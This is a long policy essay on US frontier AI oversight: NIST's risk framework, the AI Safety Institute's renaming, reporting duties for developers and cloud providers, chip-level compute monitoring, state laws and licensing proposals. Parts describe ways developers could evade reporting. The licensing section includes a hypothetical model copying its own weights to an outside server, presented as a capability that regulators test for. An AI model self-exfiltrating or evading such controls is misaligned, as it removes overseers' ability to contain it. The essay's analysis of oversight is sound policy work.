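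Finally, under "manage", the company decides whether to go ahead. It can reduce the risk, avoid it, transfer it to someone else or accept it. It should also tell customers about the risk that remains, monitor the model after release and have a way to deactivate it.

The Future of Life Institute had complained about the framework's option to accept a risk, but another passage is much stricter. NIST wrote that if a system poses catastrophic risks, the company should safely stop developing and deploying it until those risks are under control. But the company itself judges whether six workable plans out of 20 amount to a catastrophic risk. One developer might train the model to refuse questions about pathogens, another might release it unchanged, and both could claim to have followed the framework.

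### What Microsoft and Anthropic wanted from NIST

The framework's main attraction in the spring of 2023 was that it was already finished. Technology companies, including Microsoft, had helped to write it, so they were unlikely to oppose it. The president could also apply it to federal agencies and their suppliers without waiting for Congress. Google also put NIST at the centre of its plan.

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), published on 25 May, made four suggestions for building on the framework. In two of them, Microsoft promised to apply the framework to all its AI services, beginning that summer, and to have experts from outside the product team red-team high-risk systems before release. It also offered to work with other companies and government on new standards for highly capable foundation models.

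Microsoft's remaining suggestion was an executive order requiring companies that sold certain AI systems to federal agencies to attest that they were implementing the framework. The rule would cover "critical decision systems", which can significantly affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. A new NIST office would set minimum requirements for suppliers. Agencies would get standard contract language and training for their purchasing staff, and would have to follow the framework when they built AI themselves.

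This would have made the framework binding on some companies, because a supplier that lies to the government about a contract can face penalties. The new office would have had to decide which of the 72 outcomes were essential. But the proposal would have done little about the biological example, because a general-purpose chatbot is not usually a critical decision system and a developer could avoid the requirement by not selling to the government.

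Anthropic focused on NIST's budget. Its *An AI Policy Tool for Today*, published on 20 April 2023, called more money for NIST a "shovel ready" idea that had received much less attention than a new agency or a pause. Co-founder Jack Clark told VentureBeat that it was something "we could do today that doesn't require anything too wild" (*As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost*).

The accompanying memo, Anthropic's *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), asked Congress to give NIST's AI programmes $15 million and 22 positions more than they had in the 2023 fiscal year. NIST had already requested about $5 million of that money and an estimated 11 of the positions, so the memo added roughly $10 million and 11 positions. The 22 positions would have doubled the AI staff, and the $15 million was less than the cost of training one leading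 model at the time.

Anthropic wanted NIST to catalogue existing tests of AI models, check whether they were scientifically valid and design better ones. It also proposed a voluntary testbed for language models, similar to NIST's long-running programme for testing facial recognition. Developers could use the testbed to find dangers before release and compare their models with others. That programme is an encouraging precedent, but its task is much narrower. Testers can count how often a system matches the wrong face, whereas a language model may have abilities that nobody has thought to test.

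### Adapting the framework to general-purpose models

NIST had expected people to write "profiles", which adapt the framework to a particular setting. Its examples included hiring and fair housing, and it mentioned large language models as a possible subject.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity circulated drafts of a profile for general-purpose AI during 2023 and published the first full version in November. Anthony Barrett and Jessica Newman led the work, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety was a co-author. The profile kept NIST's numbered outcomes and added instructions for developers of large models. For example, NIST had told organisations to determine their risk tolerance, and the Berkeley researchers added that they should set thresholds to prevent unacceptable risks, citing NIST's sentence about catastrophic risk. They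 also recommended red-teaming for dangerous capabilities, gradual release, and, before each major investment in a model, a new decision on whether to continue.

In the biological example, the Berkeley profile would have required the company to choose a threshold before it saw the volunteers' results. That would have made a bad result harder to explain away, although the company would still have chosen the threshold itself.

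On 22 June 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that NIST would form a public working group on generative AI. Volunteers from companies, universities and other organisations would first help NIST write an official profile, and later work on testing. The group gave NIST expertise it could not afford to hire, but much of it came from the industry the profile was for.

Microsoft (2023) showed how a company could apply the four functions to frontier models in its response to a British government request that October. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review by a joint Deployment Safety Board before a model's release. The board had reviewed GPT-4. Microsoft was also preparing to have outside experts red-team any highly capable new foundation models it trained itself, with tests for biological and cyber dangers. This is good evidence that the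 framework's vocabulary suits frontier models, although the two companies had set the thresholds themselves.

### A process without a limit

The main objection to relying on the framework is that it is voluntary and describes a process without setting a limit on acceptable risk. NIST itself said that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and acknowledged that where people have not settled how much risk to tolerate, a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable. It also warned that using the framework would not by itself give companies the right incentives. As of January 2023, NIST had not yet evaluated whether the framework made AI systems more trustworthy.

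Anthropic replied that the ability to measure AI systems is "both an enabler and a prerequisite to effective regulation", and presented NIST funding as a complement to audits and legislation. It also argued that good tests could create a market for certification, which would reward developers for taking part. Anderljung and colleagues similarly wanted standards to come before licences.

I find this reply convincing about tests but not about limits. A regulator cannot enforce a rule against helping novices make weapons until someone can measure the help. But better measurement will not settle how much help is too much, because that depends on how society weighs a small chance of mass death against the model's benefits. NIST has no mandate to make that choice. Congress might also stop after the first step, a danger Woodrow Hartzog suggested when he warned senators about half-measures.

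Colorado in 2024 and Texas in 2025 passed AI laws that gave companies a legal defence in some cases if they followed NIST's framework or its generative AI profile. A voluntary document can thus acquire legal force later. But neither law set a limit on catastrophic risk, and Colorado's was mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending.

### The money and the staff

Setting standards first and rules later also depends on NIST having enough staff to write the standards. According to Anthropic, Congress had last fully met NIST's requests for AI staff and funding in fiscal year 2020, when NIST gained 12 positions. NIST requested $25 million more for 2021 and did not get all of it. Funding then stagnated between 2022 and 2023, and for 2024 NIST requested an increase of only $5 million. These figures are approximate because NIST's budget documents sometimes combine AI with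 other programmes.

Requests grew after the executive order. ARI's *Policy Recommendations*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urged the Trump administration and the new Congress to fund NIST's full request of $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing in fiscal 2025. CIO Dive reported that by mid-2025, proposed budget cuts and key staff departures had raised doubts about whether the agency could do its work.

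Two administrations and several large companies gave NIST a central part in their plans, but the evidence fairly consistently shows that its resources did not keep pace.

### The executive order and the AI Safety Institute

Executive Order 14110 gave NIST 270 days to produce documents including a generative AI companion to the framework, guidelines for red-teaming powerful models, and guidance on secure software development. NIST also had to begin work on benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, especially those that could cause harm through cyberattacks or biology. This was close to what Anthropic had requested, except that a president cannot appropriate money for the work.

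The order adopted part of Microsoft's procurement idea. It called for minimum practices, drawn partly from the framework, when agencies used AI in ways that affected people's rights or safety. It also told the White House budget office to make contracts consistent with those practices, but it did not require suppliers to attest that they followed the framework.

NIST published its generative AI profile, NIST AI 600-1, on 26 July 2024. It lists 12 risks, from invented facts to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions. It is much more specific about biological weapons than the original framework. Under the profile, a company should have a plan to test a highly capable model periodically for such dangers, and a policy for responding to the results, before developing the model. It should also set minimum thresholds for approving release. NIST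 did not set the thresholds itself, and the profile, like the framework, is voluntary.

The testing needed a permanent staff. On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department placed within NIST. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. This improved on the Alignment Research Center's position in 2023, because the tester was now a government body with a standing agreement. But the companies had signed voluntarily, and the institute had no power to delay a release.

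The institute survived the revocation of Biden's order, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would be renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The news site FedScoop saw the new name as a move away from "safety" and towards rapid development, but judged that the primary role was more or less the same. NIST (2025) described the centre as industry's main point of contact within the government for testing and research. Its tasks included helping industry develop voluntary standards and making voluntary agreements with developers, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science and technology policy.

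### The framework and the centre in late 2026

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation, and climate change from the framework, but NIST's resource site still carried version 1.0 in August 2026. That version has a category on workforce diversity and an outcome on environmental impact, but neither is important to how the framework addresses dangerous capabilities. NIST planned to formally review the framework by 2028.

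CAISI has been renamed again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The new term means AI, including today's chatbots, and not the superhuman systems that Max Tegmark wanted to prohibit.

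The US centre for AI safety is in poor condition. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and less than the increase Anthropic had proposed for NIST in 2023. In April 2026 the government fired a new director within days of appointing them. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been the centre's acting director since then.

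The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials there could soften findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The AP's report gives no example of an altered finding, but outsiders would have difficulty detecting one without published results.

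On 28 October, Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre, as reported in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. It tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

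Accuracy on written questions is only indirect evidence of how much a model would help a novice in a laboratory. DualChem also does not settle what the limits should be, a question that was already open in 2023. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

NIST is also active outside the centre. In July it introduced a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). The platform resembles the testbed Anthropic proposed three years earlier. In May NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute's consortium of outside organisations the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a wider focus that includes promoting American AI, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). In November NIST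 (2026) released draft guidance on attacks against AI agents and ways to reduce the damage, open for comment until 18 December.

NIST works openly and by consensus, which made its framework attractive in 2023. This approach is not suited to the classified cyber tests under Executive Order 14409, but it is better suited to the public criteria that the Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to write for choosing trusted partners.

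Anthropic now wants more than measurement and disclosure. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer sufficient and that governments need to play a more substantial role. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law would make it harder for a president or commerce secretary to close the centre or change its purpose, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

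## Reporting duties for developers and cloud providers

NIST's testing agreements cover only the companies that sign them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that NIST's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic left out other leading developers and did not make test results public. To learn about everyone else, the government would have to find out who is training which models. In 2023 several people proposed requiring developers, or the companies that rent them computers, to report this.

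Anderljung and colleagues argued in the July white paper that regulators who don't understand an industry may regulate the wrong companies, choose rules that don't work or cause unintended harm. Most of what officials could learn about AI models in 2023 came from private groups. Anderljung and colleagues suggested four ways to get regulators more information. Companies could volunteer it within a framework that regulators designed. The government could make disclosure compulsory, as it does for the finances of publicly traded companies. Regulators or outside auditors could inspect a developer against an established safety framework. The law could also protect employees who take safety concerns to the authorities.

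These methods work better together. A careless company can choose not to disclose anything voluntarily. Mandatory reporting covers that company too, but the company writes its own report. An auditor can check the report against the company's records, and an employee may reveal what the company has hidden from the auditor.

Reports also create a security risk, because a file describing how every leading developer protects its models would be very useful to a thief. Anderljung and colleagues advised regulators to collect only what they clearly needed, limit how long they kept it, and let few people see it. The Congressional Research Service raised a similar concern about the model details and cyber-threat data that the government may gather under Trump's June 2026 order.

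### Microsoft's "KY3C"

Under the simplest design, a developer notifies the regulator before starting a large training run. Microsoft's May 2023 blueprint included such notice among its conditions for a licence. Officials could then ask questions while the plan could still change, but a developer with something to hide might not send the notice.

Microsoft also wanted information from data centres. Its "KY3C" plan adapted know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require banks to verify their customers' identities, judge how risky they are and watch for suspicious transactions. The three Cs were cloud, customer and content:

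- **Know your cloud.** The developer of a powerful model would have to use an authorised data centre, which could be its own.
- **Know your customer.** For sensitive uses, the company dealing directly with a customer would have to know who was using the model. This could be the developer, the maker of an application or the cloud provider. Microsoft had not worked out which of them should keep the records.
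- **Know your content.** Labels would tell the public when AI had produced something such as a video or recording.

To help officials find training runs, Microsoft suggested that data-centre operators could report any use of compute large enough to be one. If an operator reported such use and no developer had given notice of a training run, the regulator would know where to begin its inquiries.

Microsoft gave no figure for how much compute should prompt a report. A developer could avoid being reported by spreading its work over several operators or training abroad. Microsoft also had a conflict of interest, because it develops AI and would have been reporting on some competitors that rent its computers.

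### Checking who rents the computers

Egan and Heim (2023) developed the cloud part of this idea in much more detail in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They started from the gap in export controls that the Future of Life Institute had pointed out in April: Chinese companies could rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. American cloud providers had no obligation to check who their customers were.

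A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned American cloud providers from renting access to advanced chips to customers in China. Egan and Heim preferred to monitor these rentals, since a provider can cut off a customer at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip. They also worried that a ban would take business from American providers and encourage China to concentrate on building its own capacity.

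Under one proposal, a customer wanting about as much compute as GPT-4's training used would give the cloud provider its registration documents, its directors' names and a short description of the project. It would also identify anyone who controlled the company or owned at least 25% of it. The provider would check these details against official registers and keep records. It would report the customer to the Commerce Department only if the customer matched a high-risk profile, for example because it had strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding or a need for far more compute than leading models used.

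To measure a customer's compute, the provider could convert the chip-hours on its bills into operations. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100 chips, each able to perform about 10^15 operations per second. Together they can perform

10^4 × 10^15 = 10^19 operations per second,

so at full speed they would reach GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations in about 24 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which would come here after about 12 and 19 days. If the customer had not completed the checks by day 24, the provider would end its access.

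This method overestimates training compute, since chips run below full speed and developers use some of the chip time for experiments. Egan and Heim say total use could be two to four times what training itself takes. The main effect of the error is that providers would check some customers unnecessarily.

Banks must report cash transactions over $10,000, so some customers avoid the reports by breaking large sums into smaller ones. An AI developer could similarly evade reporting by splitting its work among several providers or renting computing power through shell companies. Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare customer information, perhaps with cryptographic methods that reveal only the customers they have in common. Because antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share, Egan and Heim also want the government to publish guidance.

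They also thought splitting a large run would be awkward. Training works best on a single, tightly connected cluster, and a customer spending tens of millions of dollars usually has to negotiate with a sales team. This is a good argument about developers in a hurry, but a patient developer might accept the loss of efficiency.

Providers could also neglect their duties. For more than a decade, regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Egan and Heim therefore wanted substantial penalties and possibly rewards for whistleblowers.

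The scheme's largest gap was that companies that train models in their own data centres, such as Google, have no cloud provider to check them. Egan and Heim wanted to consider extending the scheme to these companies, but thought this would probably require a new executive order.

### Records inside the chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a system that would cover owners of computing hardware as well as renters. It was meant to let a government detect a forbidden training run even if another country's hackers were trying to conceal it.

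The chip's built-in software would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory, identifying the model it was helping to train. The developer would keep a record of the training data, the settings and the weights at intermediate stages. Inspectors would then choose chips at random and check that each fingerprint matched a declared training run. They could do this by verifying that repeating the training would produce the same weights. Countries that make chips would track them from the factory so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

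Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose a company owns 20,000 and secretly uses 1,000 of them, or 5%, for a forbidden run. If inspectors choose 60 at random, the probability that they miss all the chips involved is about

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046,

so they have a better than 95% chance of choosing at least one. This assumes that the chip made a record during the run and that nobody tampered with it.

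Inspectors could learn about the data and methods as well as the compute, so a government could use the system to enforce more specific rules. For instance, it could restrict training on code for cyberattacks. Shavit designed the checks to keep the data and weights confidential.

Several parts of Shavit's design depended on unsolved technical problems. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to find them. Shavit left out personal computers because monitoring them would require unacceptable surveillance. A developer that broke the rules could also copy the finished model without leaving any trace in the system.

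| Design | Who reports | What they report | To whom | An obvious way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Developer | A planned large training run | Regulator | Not sending the notice |
| KY3C | Data-centre operator | Unusually large compute use | Regulator | Using several operators or training abroad |
| KYC for compute providers | Cloud provider | High-risk customers | Commerce Department | Shell companies, or owning the chips |
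| Chip records | Chip owner | Fingerprints of weights and records of training | Inspectors | Old or untracked chips |

### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from developers and owners of computing clusters, and to propose rules requiring reports from cloud providers.

The developers' duties applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model met this definition even if it had safeguards against misuse. The interim compute thresholds determined which models the duties covered.

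A developer had to keep the government informed about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected the training process from physical and cyber attacks;
- who owned and possessed the model's weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

Until NIST finished its red-teaming guidelines, developers had to report the results of any model tests they had run involving biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, or self-replication.

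Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. This covered companies with their own data centres, which a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for cloud customers would miss. Officials could also compare the lists of clusters and training runs, and ask what any clusters without a listed run were being used for.

The rules for cloud providers concerned only foreign customers. A provider would have to report a foreign person who used its computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. It would also have to stop supplying any foreign reseller that did not report such customers, and make sure that resellers verified customers' identities. These duties rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions during a national emergency.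 Biden's message to Congress, *House Document 118-75*, linked them to the continuing emergency over malicious cyber activity.

Under the order, a foreign developer might have avoided being reported by its cloud provider by renting computing power through an American company. Egan and Heim's scheme would have checked American customers too.

The interim threshold had another loophole. A foreign customer's model counted only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. A customer could have trained the same model on a cluster half that size for twice as long, and the provider would not have had to report it.

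### The argument over the Defense Production Act

Biden imposed the duties on developers and cluster owners under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) noted that the law was 73 years old. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, also pointed out that Biden was using a Cold War law to require testing and reporting.

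Critics objected that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to secure supplies for national defence, whereas Biden was using it to supervise the safety of commercial software. The Act lets the president demand information needed to administer or enforce the Act itself. On a narrow reading, officials could ask a steelmaker how much armour plate it could produce, but not require the maker of a consumer chatbot to keep submitting safety test results.

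The Commerce Department answered this objection in a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). It pointed out that the Act expressly allows the government to collect information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Manufacturers already used AI in military aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software. Commerce therefore wanted to know which companies were building the most capable models, whether the models were reliable and how well the companies protected them from attack. It said it asked about biological weapons and other dangerous capabilities because the defence industry had to prepare for enemies who might use them.

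This is a strong defence of an occasional survey, but it is less convincing for permanent reports from every large developer, including those that do no defence work, because almost any important technology could be useful to an army. Still, Commerce could only require information under section 4.2, not stop a training run or a release. Trump revoked the order before any court had ruled on the question.

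### The January and September 2024 proposals

Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, handled this work. On 26 January 2024 BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models, asking for the information listed in section 4.2. The law generally forbids the government to publish such answers, so the public could not see them.

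Three days later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its proposal for cloud providers, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It combined section 4.2 with an order that Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, the day before leaving office. That order called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers in general, because hackers were renting American servers, using them for attacks and quickly moving to new ones.

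American cloud providers would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers, whether or not those customers used AI. They would have had to certify their procedures every year, and Commerce could have inspected them, according to Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*. When a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have had to report details such as the customer's name, address, phone number and IP address, FedScoop reported. The Secretary of Commerce could also have restricted or banned accounts for particular foreign offenders, or for customers in countries with many such offenders. Providers with good security programmes could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks.

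When Commerce asked for early comments in 2021, some people said skilled hackers would get past identity checks, and others said foreign customers would move to foreign providers. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported the goal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but thought deficiencies in the proposal would make it ineffective. The evasion objection is stronger for ordinary hacking, which may need only a few servers and a false name. A customer planning to use 10^26 operations needs a huge cluster and would have more trouble hiding from a provider's sales team.

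The second proposal, published on 11 September 2024, would have made the developers' reports quarterly. Companies would notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations and any large new cluster, including those planned for the next six months. BIS would then send them questions. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological data.

BIS thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time. This is a small burden for companies that spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run.

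The proposal's wording may have left a gap, because it applied to any "training run" above the threshold, whereas the order had counted all the compute used to train a model. The proposal did not specify whether a company had to add together two successive runs of 6 × 10^25 operations on the same model.

### One company's filing

Suppose the September proposal had taken effect. A company plans to acquire a cluster in June that can perform 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, and to begin training a model in August using 2 × 10^26 operations. It would have to notify BIS of both plans by 15 April.

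BIS sends its questions on 24 April, and the company has 30 days to answer. The company describes the training run, the security of the data centre and the staff who will have access to the weights. It has no red-team results, since the model does not exist yet. BIS considers the section on weights incomplete, so the company has 14 days to submit a complete one. If BIS then asks for clarification, the company has seven days to reply, though it can ask for more time.

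The company repeats its notice in July and starts training on 1 August. If the cluster runs at 40% of its maximum speed, training takes

2 × 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 1.2 × 10^20) ≈ 4.2 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 48 days. In early October, the company's testers find that the model can break into three of 20 practice systems without help.

The company sends its next quarterly notice on 15 October. BIS asks for the test results on 22 October, which gives the company until 21 November to supply them. The company releases the model on 1 November. Officials may therefore learn of the break-ins almost three weeks after the public gets access, even though the company has not violated the rule.

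If the company trains nothing else of that size and acquires no more large clusters, it still has to confirm this to BIS for seven consecutive quarters. After that it can stop reporting until it has something new to report.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have learned in April that the training run was coming and asked about tests much earlier than in this example. But the proposal did not tie the reports to the release date and, like the order, set no standard for the model to meet. BIS nevertheless called the information vital for ensuring that these technologies met "stringent standards for safety and reliability".

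### What the revocation ended

Both rules were still proposals when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports from developers and cluster owners, so the September proposal lost its purpose. The revocation also removed the basis for the special reports on foreign customers training large models. The government still had the answers to the January 2024 survey, but they would soon be out of date.

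The revocation left Trump's 2021 order in place, so Commerce could still require cloud providers to verify foreign customers. It did not change the Defense Production Act either, so Commerce could have sent AI companies another survey if the new administration had wanted one.

The administration's June 2026 order relies instead on voluntary cyber tests. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider whether to require tests before release. It also mentioned that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Evidently the government can act against a model even when there is no regular reporting system, but it first has to learn about the model some other way.

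### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the same general compute threshold as Biden's order. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and respond to safety incidents. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment.

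Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects certain employees who report dangers, and large developers can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

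Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Like SB 53, the act requires large developers to publish their safety plans, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. It creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

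SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require disclosure, and California's SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, so together they cover two of the white paper's four methods. Neither requires advance notice of a training run or a list of computing clusters, the parts of section 4.2 most likely to reveal a developer unknown to officials. However, anyone can read a published framework and complain if the company ignores it, whereas the federal reports were confidential.

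The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This approach is reasonable for companies that care about their reputations, but it does less about a company that publishes a weak framework and follows it.

### Attempts to override them

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argued that states sometimes regulate beyond their borders and interfere with interstate commerce. He also objected that Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false results. But a president cannot repeal a state law this way, so Trump needed help from Congress or the courts.

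In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft AI bill. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and, in exchange, bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording would probably cover much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

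*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft in September. Like the House draft, it would override state AI laws, but it would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. For someone who mainly wants strict oversight, this is a much better trade than the House draft, because the states' transparency laws do not let them block a model.

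Congress had not passed either proposal by early December 2026. Smith (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026) thinks the Democrats' midterm victory could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

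## Licensing the training and release of models

A company could have filed every report that section 4.2 required and then released a model that had failed the company's own safety tests. Under a licensing regime it would have needed the government's permission first, and the government could have withdrawn that permission later. The difference matters most when nobody is sure whether a model is dangerous, because a company that needs a licence has to wait until it has satisfied officials, while one that only has to report can go ahead unless they find a legal way to stop it.

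### The designs of 2023

Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the US military, proposed a licensing regime in the Senate on 8 March 2023, two weeks before the pause letter. It would cover models, the computing power used to build them, and trained models whose developers gave away the weights. The government could forbid companies from sharing models above a certain size and capability freely around the world, and could require security guarantees before deployment. Much of this was meant to keep American models away from rival countries.

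Sam Altman proposed a broader version on 16 May, when Senator John Kennedy asked him which rules he would write. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. It would set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers, and independent auditors would check that companies met them.

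The written testimony was more cautious. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. Registration is weaker than licensing because a company has to tell the government what it is doing but does not have to wait for approval. The written version also left out the new agency and the power to withdraw a licence. It did ask for internal and external testing before release, publication of the results, and standards that a wide range of experts would keep up to date.

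Microsoft's blueprint of 25 May had two licences. To get one for a highly capable model, a developer would have to:

- notify the regulator before a large training run;
- assess the risks, looking especially for dangerous or unexpected capabilities;
- have its own staff and outside experts test the model extensively before release;
- stop at several checkpoints along the way;
- limit deployment according to the risk, and monitor the model afterwards.

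The second licence was for the data centres used to train and run such models. Their operators would have to meet requirements for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and possibly comply with export controls. Developers could use only licensed data centres, so a developer that never applied for a model licence would have trouble finding anywhere legal to train. Microsoft's KY3C plan for checking customers was part of the same scheme.

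Anderljung and colleagues proposed licensing the wide deployment of models and, less confidently, "potentially" their development. They saw reasons to license development too, because someone could steal a model before release, companies use models internally and try them out on small groups first, and some models may never go on general release. A development licence might require good security, a record of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. They thought licences were warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other regulation looked inadequate. Applying them to the models of 2023 could have been excessive.

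On 8 September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a short framework for an AI law that put licensing first. An independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. The rest of the framework covered lawsuits against AI companies, export controls, transparency, and protections for consumers and children.

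| Proposal | What would need permission | Main conditions | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, March | Sharing or deploying models above a certain size and capability | Guarantees of security | The government |
| Altman, May | Any effort above a capability threshold | Safety standards, capability tests, independent audits | A new agency |
| Microsoft, May | Highly capable models; AI data centres | Notice, risk assessment, testing, checkpoints, monitoring; secure facilities | A new regulator |
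| White paper, July | Wide deployment, and potentially development | Compliance with safety standards | Left open |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, September | General-purpose models like GPT-4; models for high-risk uses | Risk management, testing, data governance, incident reports | An independent oversight body |

The senators' framework would have covered a model that millions of people were already using, while the white paper aimed at models that did not exist yet, so someone could support one and oppose the other. The framework was an outline rather than a bill, and it specified neither a compute threshold nor a test result that would make a company lose its licence.

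### One model under a full regime

No proposal contained a complete procedure, but Microsoft's conditions and the white paper's two licences can be combined into one. Suppose a company applies in January for a development licence to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The application names the data centre and the staff who will have access to the weights, and includes a risk assessment. The main worry is Altman's example of a model copying itself, in this case to a stranger's server. Doing so takes ten steps, such as finding a vulnerable machine and moving its own weights there, and the company's previous model completed three.

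The regulator grants the licence in March with conditions. The company must keep the weights in the licensed data centre, repeat the ten-step test after each quarter of the run, and stop if the model completes seven steps.

Halfway through training, the model completes four. After three quarters of the run it completes eight, so the company stops while inspectors check whether the model could reach the internet from the cluster. The pause lasts 30 days. If the company is using 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, the idle time costs up to

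100,000 × $2 × 24 × 30 = $144 million.

The company can use the chips for other work, so the real loss is smaller. It still has a strong reason to press the regulator for a quick decision, and a regulator with few staff may struggle to resist. Licensing only deployment would avoid this problem, but then nobody outside the company would check the cluster's security before the model was finished.

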